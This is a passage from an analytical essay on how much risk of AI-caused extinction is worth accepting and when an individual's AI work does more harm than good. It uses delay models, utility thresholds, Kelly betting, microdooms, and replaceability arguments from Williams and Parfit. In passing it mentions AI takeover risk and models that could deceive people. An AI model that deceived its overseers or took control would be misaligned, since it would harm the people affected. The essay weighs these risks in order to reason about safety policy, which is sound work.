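If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, the answer is 3.4%. The option of waiting therefore brings the threshold down from 97% to 19% or less, with the same 1,400-year lives at stake. For a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay is only eight months. For a starting risk of 50%, it is just over nine years. (A reader also found a mistake in Bostrom's table. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a delay of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

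Under this model, a researcher who thinks that launching now would carry a 10% risk should wait if safety work can cut that risk by more than about 20% a year, and otherwise launch at once. So even someone who cares only about living people and hopes to live for centuries may have to oppose a launch that passes the go/no-go test.

Impatience also lowers the go/no-go threshold. If a year of life loses 3% of its value for each year it is delayed, centuries of extra life are worth much less today, and the threshold falls from 97% to 44%.

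Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after companies have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan depends on developers being willing and able to stop at that point, and he points out that any current lead over competitors is only a few months. He also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret military programmes.

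Bostrom also considers extending life without superintelligence, which some readers thought was the best alternative and had still been left out. He agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine could make a much longer wait sensible, perhaps 50 years. But he never estimates how likely such medicine is, although his whole case for hurrying depends on how many people would otherwise die.

### How much is being rich worth?

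Economists usually count higher consumption as the main benefit of AI, so the risk they would accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones models a planner who can run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly that value falls. The tolerable risk rises greatly if the AI also reduces mortality, because a rich person may have little use for a second yacht but would still like another decade of good health.

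Two economists in Warsaw and Vienna show just how sensitive the threshold is. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, measure consumption, C, as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. They calculate wellbeing with a standard formula,

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

in which θ describes how sharply the curve bends. When θ is close to 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C. Every doubling of consumption then adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich a person already is. When θ is 2, it becomes 1 − 1/C, which can never exceed 1. Someone who consumes ten times the survival level already has 90% of all the wellbeing that money could ever give her.

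In their main comparison, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without AI and by 30% a year with it, and people discount the future by 3% a year. If θ is 1, the threshold for immediate extinction is 45%. If θ is 2, which they consider realistic, the threshold is 0.00115%. That is one in 87,000, which they round to one in 100,000 in the text. Other growth and discount rates give thresholds from 5.5% to 91% when θ is 1, and from one in 735,000 to one in 75,000 when θ is 2.

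The threshold of one in 100,000 depends on a strange assumption about how rich people already are. Working backwards from both main thresholds implies that the average person in the model starts out consuming about 47,000 times what she needs to survive. If survival costs $2 a day, she spends $34 million a year. She already has 99.998% of the wellbeing that consumption can provide, so she won't risk her life for more. If she starts at 20 times the survival level, or $40 a day, the same formulas give a threshold of 2.7%. At 100 times, the threshold is 0.5%. Growiec and Prettner are right that a realistic aversion to risk makes the threshold much lower, but in their own model it is one in a few dozen or a few hundred for ordinary people.

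In the permissive version of the model, with θ at 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were no AI at all. But the same planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. A researcher who uses this model to justify building AI should also want society to spend far more on making it safe.

### People who do not exist yet

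Bostrom's calculations take a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist anyway. The impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people, who would be lost to extinction, and this can lower the threshold enormously. Bostrom once made what Häggström calls a conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If each of them lived for 80 years, extinction would lose 8 × 10¹⁷ years of life. Giving 8 billion people another 1,360 years each would add about 10¹³ years. The threshold would then be about one in 74,000, or one in 5 million if AI added only 20 years to each life.

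These figures assume that the future people would exist even if humanity never built AI, and that they would gain nothing from AI. Both assumptions are doubtful. Without AI, humanity might destroy itself in a way that AI could have prevented. Growiec and Prettner report that the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. That leaves nearly 7 points for all other causes, or a little under 0.1% a year.

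If AI could remove those other dangers, the impersonal view would also favour building it eventually, but after a much longer wait. The harm from each year of delay would be the small chance that humanity perishes in that year, rather than the deaths of 2.5% of people. If safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, humanity should wait until that risk has fallen to about 0.8%. Starting from 20%, that takes 30 years, compared with eight months on the person-affecting view.

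Philosophers have long disputed which view is right. Defenders of person-affecting views say that nobody is wronged by not being born. One of Bostrom's readers added that if every possible future person counts fully, the billions alive today count for almost nothing by comparison. Another replied that if earlier generations had considered only themselves, they would have risked everything for the slightest chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom said that he regards the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible position, not as his view all things considered.

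People alive now also care about what comes after them, so a purely selfish calculation doesn't describe their own wishes. Bostrom discusses people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake, and answers that others would hurry for their parents' sake. This covers only relatives who are already alive, so one reader reran his delay model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

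The table shows how much the threshold depends on what people count. The rows that name nobody apply the formulas above to other assumptions.

| Threshold | What humanity would gain | What the threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1,360 more years of life each (Bostrom) | only living people count, and the choice is now or never |
| 45% | growth of 30% a year (Growiec and Prettner) | each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last |
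| 44% | 1,360 more years each | future years lose 3% of their value annually |
| 33% | 20 more years each (Bostrom) | only living people count |
| 19% | 1,360 more years each | humanity can wait while the risk falls by 10% a year |
| 2.7% | growth of 30% a year | wellbeing has a ceiling, and people start at $40 a day |
| 2% | answers to the greatest questions (Aaronson) | his own judgement of what they are worth |
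| 0.8% | protection from other existential dangers | future people count, and humanity can wait |
| 1 in 87,000 | growth of 30% a year (Growiec and Prettner) | wellbeing has a ceiling, and people start out very rich |
| 1 in 5 million | 20 more years each | 10¹⁶ future people count, and would exist without AI |

A 10% risk is below the first five thresholds and above the other five. An engineer who puts the risk at 10% can approve of building advanced AI without contradicting herself, but only if she holds assumptions like those in the top half of the table and would apply them to other issues. If she says that climate policy should protect people who will be born in 2200, she can't ignore those people when she thinks about AI. These thresholds are for deciding whether to build advanced AI at all, and deciding whether to build it slightly sooner requires a different calculation.

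### Never bet everything

Some critics, borrowing an argument from gambling, think expected value is the wrong test when a loss would be final. Suppose a woman can bet on a coin that lands in her favour 75% of the time and doubles her stake when it does. If she bets all her money every time, her average wealth after ten rounds is $58 for every dollar she started with. But this average comes entirely from the 5.6% chance that she wins all ten rounds, and otherwise she ends with nothing. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run, which here is half her money each round. If she bets that much, she typically has about $3.70 for every starting dollar after ten rounds, and she never goes broke.

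Under the Kelly rule for sizing bets, a gambler never stakes everything if there is any chance of losing. Most technologies are consistent with this rule, because humanity can recover from a failed drug or a reactor accident and try something else. Developing a technology that could cause extinction stakes everything, so on this argument humanity should refuse the bet even if the expected value is excellent.

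Taken literally, the argument sets the acceptable risk of extinction at exactly zero, whatever the benefits, because Kelly's rule amounts to valuing money by its logarithm, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. That threshold is too strict. As Häggström points out, even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Refusing to build AI isn't perfectly safe either, if AI could protect humanity from other dangers.

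The argument is more convincing when the gamble is repeated, because any fixed risk of ruin, taken often enough, ends in ruin, as with Häggström's 35 releases. Bostrom instead imagines one operation that cures the patient. If a single successful launch made humanity safe, there would be no long run of bets and Kelly's reasoning would be much weaker, but it applies fully if each model only leads to a stronger and riskier one. Gamblers who follow Kelly also divide their money into smaller bets and adjust them as they go. The equivalent for AI is to build systems in small steps and stop when something goes wrong, which helps only as long as humanity can survive a failure at each step.

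### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Very low thresholds are also problematic, because they come from multiplying a small probability by a huge loss, as Blaise Pascal did when he argued that even a slim chance of eternal happiness made it worth believing in God. A one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström considers a lot for a single product. If the 10¹⁶ future people count as well, it amounts to 10 billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people who settle other galaxies, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ can mean trillions of expected deaths, and even crossing a street would be hard to justify. Häggström takes expected deaths very seriously but won't declare a risk forbidden on this basis alone. He now also considers future generations an impractical detour in the argument about AI, because he fears that AI could kill the people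 alive now by 2030.

The same problem affects the highest thresholds. Bostrom admits that his figure of 1,400 years is fairly arbitrary. If superintelligence let people live for a million years, his go/no-go formula would justify launching it with only a one-in-25,000 chance of survival. Anyone who distrusts enormous numbers in arguments against AI should distrust them here too. A 10% risk to 8 billion living people avoids this problem because the probability isn't tiny and the number of people isn't astronomical.

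## When does one person's work on AI do more harm than good?

An engineer decides only whether to add her own work to that of thousands of other people, not whether humanity builds advanced AI. She therefore needs to know how her work changes the risk, as well as whether her p(doom) exceeds the threshold for humanity as a whole.

Suppose AI has a 60% chance of killing everyone, and a woman's job lowers that to 59.999%. Among 8 billion people, her work prevents 80,000 expected deaths. Now suppose the chance is only 1%, and her job raises it to 1.001%. The world is far safer than in the first case, but her work causes 80,000 expected deaths.

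In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of an AI disaster depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. If he is right, his high estimate of the risk is not a reason for his staff to quit. But if people's choices can lower the risk, they can also raise it, so Anthropic's staff have to work out which effect their own choices have.

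Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* calculates the value of reducing the risk of AI takeover by multiplying the change in the probability of avoiding takeover by the value of the future without one. The total risk of takeover does not appear in this formula, but it does matter for another kind of work Forethought considers, which would make the future better if there is no takeover. Someone who tries to make a world with safe superintelligence fairer achieves nothing if AI takes over first, so her work is worth half as much at a takeover risk of 50% as at zero.

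### Bringing the launch forward

The total risk also matters for capabilities work, because hurrying does more damage when safety researchers still have a lot of danger to remove. A simple model illustrates how much more. It assumes that humanity launches superintelligence once, that the launch either kills everyone or ends death, and that only people alive now count. The probability that the launch kills everyone is p, which excludes takeovers that people survive.

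Let h be the share of living people who die each year from causes that a successful launch would end. If it would end all causes of death, h is about 0.76%, because 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, out of 8.2 billion alive. Let r be the relative yearly rate at which waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe. If r is 10%, waiting a year lowers a 20% risk to about 18%. Suppose an engineer's work brings the launch forward by a small fraction of a year, s.

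- Some people who would have died before the launch now live to see it, and they benefit if it succeeds. As a share of everyone alive, the expected gain is (1 − p)hs.
- Safety researchers have less time, so the risk is higher by rps. Everyone dies if the launch fails, so the expected loss is also rps.

Her work helps living people if (1 − p)h is greater than rp, which is true whenever

p < h / (h + r).

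If waiting lowers the risk by a tenth each year, the break-even probability is about 7%. If someone who puts the risk at 10% brings the launch forward by one day, 170,000 more people live to see it, and 90% of them, or 153,000, can be expected to benefit. But the risk also rises by about 0.0027 percentage points, which amounts to 225,000 expected deaths. At a risk of 5%, launching a day earlier saves about 162,000 expected lives and causes about 112,000 expected deaths.

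The size of an engineer's contribution, s, cancels out, so she can't defend her work by saying that her contribution is small. At a risk of 10%, an engineer who brings the launch of superintelligence forward by one minute saves about 106 expected lives and loses 156, and a company that brings it forward by a month saves and loses lives in the same ratio. If 10,000 engineers together bring the launch forward by a year, each accounts for 53 minutes on average, which at these rates loses about 2,600 more expected lives than it saves. Many of them may make no difference to the date while a few change it by days, but an engineer who can't tell which group she is in should go by the average.

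By the same rule, when the risk is 10%, speeding up AI by a year benefits living people only if it adds less than about 0.7 percentage points to the risk. Adding that much risk a hundred times would mean roughly an even chance of extinction, but it would also bring the launch forward by a century, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead in a century without a launch. People who still find this appalling are probably thinking of those who will be born in the meantime.

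Bostrom's formula for the best delay has almost the same form as this model's, but his gives 19% where this one gives 7%, mainly because he uses a yearly death rate of 2.5%. The actual rate is less than a third of that because much of the world's population is young. The lower rate is better for judging a small change of date in the near future, and Bostrom's is better for delays of decades, since the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age.

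The model favors speed in one respect, because it assumes that a person who dies just before the launch loses as much as a person the launch kills. That is reasonable if success means living for centuries. But if success added only 20 years to each life, someone who died waiting would lose those 20 years, while a failed launch would take about 60 years from the average person (the 40 she had left anyway plus the 20 extra). The harm from hurrying would then count three times as much, and the break-even risk at r = 10% would fall from 7% to 2.5%.

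### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, b replaces h. Here b is the yearly existential risk from sources other than AI, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. Speeding up AI then helps only if p is below b / (b + r), which is about 1% if b is 0.1% and r is 10%.

A model that Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom lists among the forerunners of his own, gives the same result by a different method. Binder asks when humanity should launch superintelligence, given a one-off risk from launching and a background risk that accumulates while it waits. The best time is when the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch equals the yearly background risk. If the launch risk is 1% and falls by 10% a year, the chance of success is 99% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, so this is the best time to launch if the background risk is about 0.1% a year.

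Binder's question is about all of humanity and the engineer's is about her own small effect on the launch date, but both have the same answer because moving the launch slightly earlier or later than the best date makes no difference. If developers will launch while the risk is still above 1%, anyone who speeds them up makes humanity's survival less likely. If they would wait until the risk was far below 1%, speeding them up would help.

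| How fast waiting lowers the risk | Speed helps people alive now if the risk is below | Speed helps humanity survive if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 43% | 9% |
| 10% a year | 7% | 1% |
| 25% a year | 3% | 0.4% |
| 50% a year | 1.5% | 0.2% |

An engineer who puts the risk at 10% can therefore think that her capabilities work is good for people alive now, but only if she thinks each year of waiting lowers the risk by less than about 7% of its level. If she counts future generations fully, that limit is 0.9%. For someone who puts the risk at 50%, the limit is 0.8% for people alive now and 0.1% if she counts future generations fully.

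These limits are much stricter than those for deciding whether to build advanced AI at all, because the engineer is comparing a launch with a slightly later one, which has nearly all the same benefits. She could believe that superintelligence will give everyone a thousand years of life, and that a 10% risk would be well worth it if the only alternative were never building it, and still do harm by getting it built a week sooner.

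### How fast does waiting lower the risk?

Nobody has measured r, and people who agree on the total risk can disagree about r by a factor of ten or more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. If that means halving the risk in two years, r is about 35% and the break-even probability for living people is about 2%. Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Even if extinction made up only a tenth of that, its probability would be 2.5%, which is above break-even, and faster development would be harming the people alive today. His call for a slower pace is consistent with these numbers.

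Amodei thinks r used to be lower. In the same essay, he says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He likens studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, and calls current models an almost endless gold mine. If he is right, an engineer who speeds AI up now may take away a valuable year of safety research, whereas researchers would have learned little from an extra year in 2023.

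Bostrom's plan to develop quickly and then pause likewise depends on r being highest once developers have the real system. In one case where that system would normally take five years to build, the best time to launch in his model is after 1.3 years. This could justify capabilities work even at quite a high p, provided that developers do pause and make use of the months when r is highest. If they deploy as soon as they can, the engineer's work only makes the danger arrive sooner.

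Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less hopeful about a short delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland says that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and doubts that developers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. In the model, slower progress on safety raises the break-even probability, which favors speed, but people who think alignment is hard also tend to have a high p. At r = 5% the break-even for living people is 13%, still far below the estimate of someone who puts the risk at 50%.

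Estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also give a rough figure for r. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation secures ten years for safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. If time alone explained the difference, the risk would fall by about 21% a year, and the break-even for living people would be about 3%. But the ten-year plan also comes with far more investment in safety and much more willing governments. An engineer who slows AI down by an hour brings neither, so waiting alone probably lowers the risk by less than 21% a year.

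The risk may not decline smoothly. It could stay level for years and then drop when someone finds a method that works, in which case most weeks of delay would be worthless and a few would be very valuable. An engineer who can't predict the breakthrough still has to rely on the average value of a week's delay, but that average becomes harder to estimate. Bostrom also describes how a pause could create danger later. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains large models, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ends, and society would have had less practice with weaker systems.

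In that case r could even be negative, meaning that delay makes things worse. The more familiar reason to fear this is that a careful developer who slows down may let a careless one launch first. Suppose a careful company's launch would carry a 10% risk and its rival's 20%. If each month of delay by the careful company makes the rival 5 percentage points more likely to launch first, it adds half a percentage point to the total risk, while a month of safety research at r = 10% removes less than a tenth of a point. When r is negative, there is no break-even probability, and the careful company's engineers do good by working faster at any p.

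This assumes that a month is enough to lose a lead, which is fairly realistic. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It is harder to establish that one's own employer is the more careful company. With the same numbers, an engineer at the rival company does harm at any p by working faster. If the staff of each company think theirs is the safer one, at least one group is mistaken and is helping the more dangerous company.

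The race is also no reason to speed up an industry that could slow down together. If every developer waits a month, nobody gains on anybody else, and r is again just the rate at which safety improves. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to get an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks developers should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. So an engineer who thinks a unilateral delay would be harmful may still want a general one, and she can't assume that r is negative for every proposal to slow AI down.

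### How much time anyone can buy

Even large decisions seem to change the date only slightly. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but carried on with its research. In the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. With p and r both at 10%, a delay of two and a half days would still save about 180,000 more expected lives than it lost. At a p of 5%, it would lose about 120,000 more than it saved.

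A rule for the whole industry would do more. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. Gould and Bostock tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of the final stages of AI development (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). They found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one.

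One engineer presumably changes the date of superintelligence by far less than any of this, so if she wants to delay it, helping to get such a rule adopted could easily matter more than whether she resigns. In the example above, 10,000 average engineers account for one year, so one accounts for about 53 minutes. She might well be unable to bring a four-month rule into force a day earlier, but raising the chance that it is adopted at all by one percentage point would be worth about 30 hours of expected delay, more than thirty times her share of the engineering.

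### Safety work and the microdoom

People who estimate the effect of safety work sometimes count in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe is extinction, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 expected lives among 8 billion people, whether the total risk falls from 50% to 49.9999% or from 5% to 4.9999%. A charity that saved a life for every $5,000 would need $40 million to save as many.

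An estimate of how many microdooms one researcher averts depends almost entirely on its assumptions about the whole field. Suppose 350 people work on AI safety.

- If expanding the field to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and each newcomer contributes equally, then each averts about 10 microdooms.
- If 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points, but the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, the 351st averts about 50 microdooms. If 3,500 people were already at work, the next would avert only 5.
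- If the existing 350 people cut the risk by 10 points between them, they avert 286 microdooms each on average. If the most productive tenth do nine tenths of the good, the rest average 32.

An extra researcher would probably add less than the average of 286, because the first people in a field usually take the most promising problems. All three calculations also start from a guess that enough safety researchers can lower the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. If the true reduction is a tenth as large, every result is also a tenth as large. And someone else may do the same research a little later anyway, in which case the first researcher may deserve only part of the credit.

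A person who multiplies several guesses together and finds that her career is worth 80,000 lives has some reason to suspect the guesses. Most careers achieve far less, even in charities that measure their results, and an estimate far above the usual range is more likely to be a large overestimate than a small one. This is a reason to lower the estimate, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero, since a field that might affect whether 8 billion people survive could well be an exception.

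For people who count future generations, averting a microdoom may be worth far more than 8,000 lives, but how much more depends on the other dangers humanity faces. If every later century had a one-in-six risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last only about six more centuries after surviving AI. If safe superintelligence instead made humanity secure for millions of years, averting a microdoom would be worth thousands of times as much.

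The value of safety work doesn't depend on p only if the work lowers the risk by the same absolute amount whatever p is. It might instead lower the risk by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is one millionth, the work saves 4,000 expected lives when the risk is 50% but only 400 when it is 5%, so a pessimist has ten times as much reason to do it.

Neither assumption can hold at the extremes. When the risk is nearly zero, there is hardly any risk to remove, and when it is nearly 100%, the problem may be so hard that one more researcher makes no difference. A common way to allow for both is to assume that her work shifts the odds of catastrophe by a fixed proportion. The change in risk is then proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe. This change is greatest at 50%, about a fifth as large at 5% or 95%, and a twenty-fifth as large at 1% or 99%. Someone almost certain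 of a catastrophe would then have little more reason to do safety research than someone almost certain there is no danger.

Safety work could backfire by persuading someone to launch. Suppose a government fears a 1% chance every year of destruction in a war, and thinks superintelligence would protect it. If it uses its own survival instead of humanity's in the formula, it will launch as soon as the risk is below 9%, though humanity would be better off waiting for 1%. A technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% would lead this government to launch immediately. The researcher who published it would have done harm if the government would otherwise have waited long enough for the risk to fall below 8%, or for a treaty to prevent the launch. Her work would still have helped if the government would otherwise have launched at 9%.

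### Jobs that do both

Many jobs make AI safer and also bring it nearer. If r is 10%, bringing superintelligence forward by an hour raises the risk by about one part in 88,000 of its current level (0.10 / 8,760 hours). Ignoring the benefits of an earlier launch, a researcher who does this has to cut the risk by at least that fraction to avoid doing harm. The requirement is lower if we count the people an earlier launch would save from dying during that hour. Counting only people alive today, a cut of one part in about 280,000 is enough if the total risk is 10%. If the total risk is 50%, the requirement falls only slightly, to one part in 95,000.

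These figures can be compared with the estimates for safety researchers. Suppose a researcher averts 10 microdooms over her career but also speeds AI up, perhaps because her methods make the models more useful. At a total risk of 10%, and again ignoring the benefits of speed, she can bring the launch forward by almost nine hours before she does more harm than good. At 50%, the limit is less than two hours, because each hour of lost time does five times as much harm. So a high p seems to be the best reason for taking such a job, but it also makes the job's side effects more serious.

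The same calculation applies to a whole company. Amodei argues that Anthropic makes its competitors more careful. When job candidates turn down other companies because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies why, and he says the companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. But he acknowledges a "real tension", because being ahead gives a company more influence on its rivals and also accelerates the field. Suppose Anthropic's existence has brought superintelligence six months nearer. At r = 10%, Anthropic would need to have cut the risk by a relative 5% or so to compensate, for example from 21% to 20%. The required cut is larger if a slowdown would do more good. At r = 35%, the rate that fits a generous reading of Amodei's own remarks about extra time, the cut would have to be about 16%.

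An Anthropic employee can be fairly confident that her work helps and still be wrong to do it. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that it averts 10 microdooms, because her company sets a good example, and a 25% chance that it adds 30, because the company mainly speeds up the race. Her expected effect on the risk of catastrophe is then zero. If she has underestimated the harm even slightly, her work increases the risk on average, even though it probably reduces it.

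## Does it matter that someone else would do the work anyway?

An engineer who learns that her share in speeding up AI accounts for about 2,600 expected deaths can reply that if she quit, her employer would hire someone else and just as many people would die. Her employer can similarly reply that if the company closed, its rivals would presumably build the same technology. Either reply can be true without the other, though people often treat them as one argument. An ordinary programmer is easy to replace even at a company so far ahead that nobody else could build its models, while a brilliant researcher can be irreplaceable at a company whose rivals are a month behind.

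Both replies are about counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if a person does the work and what happens if she doesn't. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if she declined.

### George the chemist

The best-known philosophical case comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has a new doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory's work will continue even if George refuses. He also knows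 that the job would then go to a man without scruples, who would push the research along with more zeal.

If only results count, George should take the job, since his family gains and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams thought utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, would have to call this obviously right, and he rejected their answer. He held that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the zealous chemist's. George has also built his life partly around convictions such as his opposition to these weapons. Williams argued that requiring him to drop them whenever other people's plans change which action produces the most wellbeing is an attack on his integrity.

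Williams didn't dispute the older chemist's sums. If a substitute would do a share k of whatever a person does in a job, her counterfactual impact is (1 − k) times the effect of her work. When k is 0.9, the engineer whose work causes 2,600 expected deaths adds only 260 to the number that would have occurred without her. By the same calculation, a safety researcher who averts 10 microdooms adds only 1 to the 9 her substitute would have averted. Since the discount applies to both good and harm, nobody can use it to excuse the harm she does and still take full credit for the good.

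| What she would do in the job | What the substitute would do | What changes if she takes it |
|---|---|---|
| add 10 microdooms | add 10 | nothing |
| add 10 | add 9 | 1 more |
| add 10 | add 12 | 2 fewer |
| avert 10 | avert 9 | 1 fewer |
| add 10 and avert 8 | add 10 and avert 4 | 4 fewer |

George is in the third row. As long as k is below 1, a harmful job stays harmful, though perhaps only slightly, and taking it improves matters only if the substitute would be worse. The last row is closer to how a conscientious AI engineer might describe herself: anyone in her position would speed AI up, but she also argues for precautions that others wouldn't bother with. Her work still does more harm than good, and the world is better off only because she has kept out someone worse. To be confident of that, she has to know a good deal about the person she kept out, and most engineers, unlike George,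 have no one to tell them who that would have been.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that many people could do more good in a lucrative career, even a morally controversial one, than in a charity, if they gave away much of their pay. Someone else would do nearly the same work in either job, but the other banker probably wouldn't donate. By this reasoning, if a charity can save a life for $5,000, the engineer could make up for 260 expected deaths by donating $1.3 million, which someone with valuable shares might manage over a career. If no one would replace her, she would need to donate $13 million. In both cases she would need to give far more if she thought extinction was worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

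### How replaceable is an engineer?

Frontier AI companies have plenty of applicants. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since it began. The jobs pay extremely well, and when a researcher leaves, her colleagues know her work and can continue it. Once AI systems can do most of an AI researcher's work, a company could replace her by running more copies of a model, and k could get very close to 1.

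High pay is also evidence that an engineer is hard to replace. A company that offers someone a fortune presumably expects the next candidate to be much less useful. An engineer can't easily believe both that she is worth millions of dollars a year and that anybody could do her job.

In 2015, MacAskill's own organisation, 80,000 Hours, wrote that it had overemphasised replaceability. When one engineer withdraws from a field, pay rises a little, which attracts some newcomers but also leads employers to hire fewer people. Suppose a 1% rise in pay brings in 0.5% more engineers and makes employers want 1.5% fewer. Each engineer who withdraws then reduces the total by 1.5 / (0.5 + 1.5), or three quarters of an engineer, so k for the whole industry is 25%. When the skills needed are very rare, higher pay brings in hardly anyone, and k is close to zero.

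The substitute also leaves a job behind. If he comes from another frontier company that can't replace him, her employer is unaffected, but the industry has lost an engineer. If he leaves safety research, her refusal could do more harm than good. Suppose he would have averted one microdoom there, saving 8,000 lives in expectation, and nobody takes over his research. Declining a job in which she would have added 260 deaths then leads to far more deaths than it prevents. The calculation should also include what she does next. An engineer who moves from capabilities work to safety work does more to reduce the risk than one who moves to a rival to do the same work.

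Hiring a substitute also doesn't undo the effects of a public resignation. Anthropic can find someone else to do pretraining, but that won't end the argument Coxon started. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in a heading of *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. That is more plausible for the first few people who do it than for the hundredth.

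### What people do together

One engineer's contribution to AI is tiny, but the British philosopher Jonathan Glover argued that tiny contributions to a harm should not be counted as zero. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village of a hundred people at lunchtime. Each bandit eats one villager's bowl of a hundred beans and plainly harms that villager. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but everyone goes just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that we should divide the harm among the acts that add up to it, which makes each bandit responsible for the loss of one lunch.

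This leaves open the case where another bandit is waiting outside the village to take whatever a reluctant one leaves. Here Glover discussed a principle from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that even if a lie comes to rule the world, it should not do so through me. He was wary of a strict form of this principle, since a person could avoid doing wrong herself at other people's expense. But he also thought that people who use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway often forget the side effects of refusing, such as the example it sets.

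In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit used an imagined rescue to show why substitutes matter. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to lift them out. Five people are available, and one could go elsewhere and save ten others on her own. She ought to go, because the other four will save all the miners without her. If she credited herself with a quarter of the rescue, or 25 lives, she would wrongly stay.

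But Parfit denied that the same reasoning excuses everyone who takes part in a harm. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, yet together they killed him. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He defined the group who together cause a harm as the smallest group that would have prevented it if all its members had acted differently.

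Parfit's test is awkward to apply to AI. If every engineer at the frontier companies quit and was replaced, the group would have to include the replacements, who so far have only been willing to take the jobs. Whether an engineer is complicit in a harm she couldn't have prevented is a further moral question. But Parfit's point also matters in practice, because people who can't change anything individually may be able to change a great deal together, and the same is true of companies.

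### Would another company build it?

A company has a better excuse than its engineers do if its rivals are close behind and less careful. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that developers lower the risk by taking expensive precautions, such as closer monitoring or a delay when something looks dangerous, and that they need a lead to do so. If the leaders paused, he says, the others would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so a pause would do less good on his view than on Hubinger's. Amodei makes a similar claim about countries, warning that not building AI may leave it to "authoritarian powers".

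One reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated Anthropic's position by supposing that things have an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic is certain to be first unless it stops, stopping doubles the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%.

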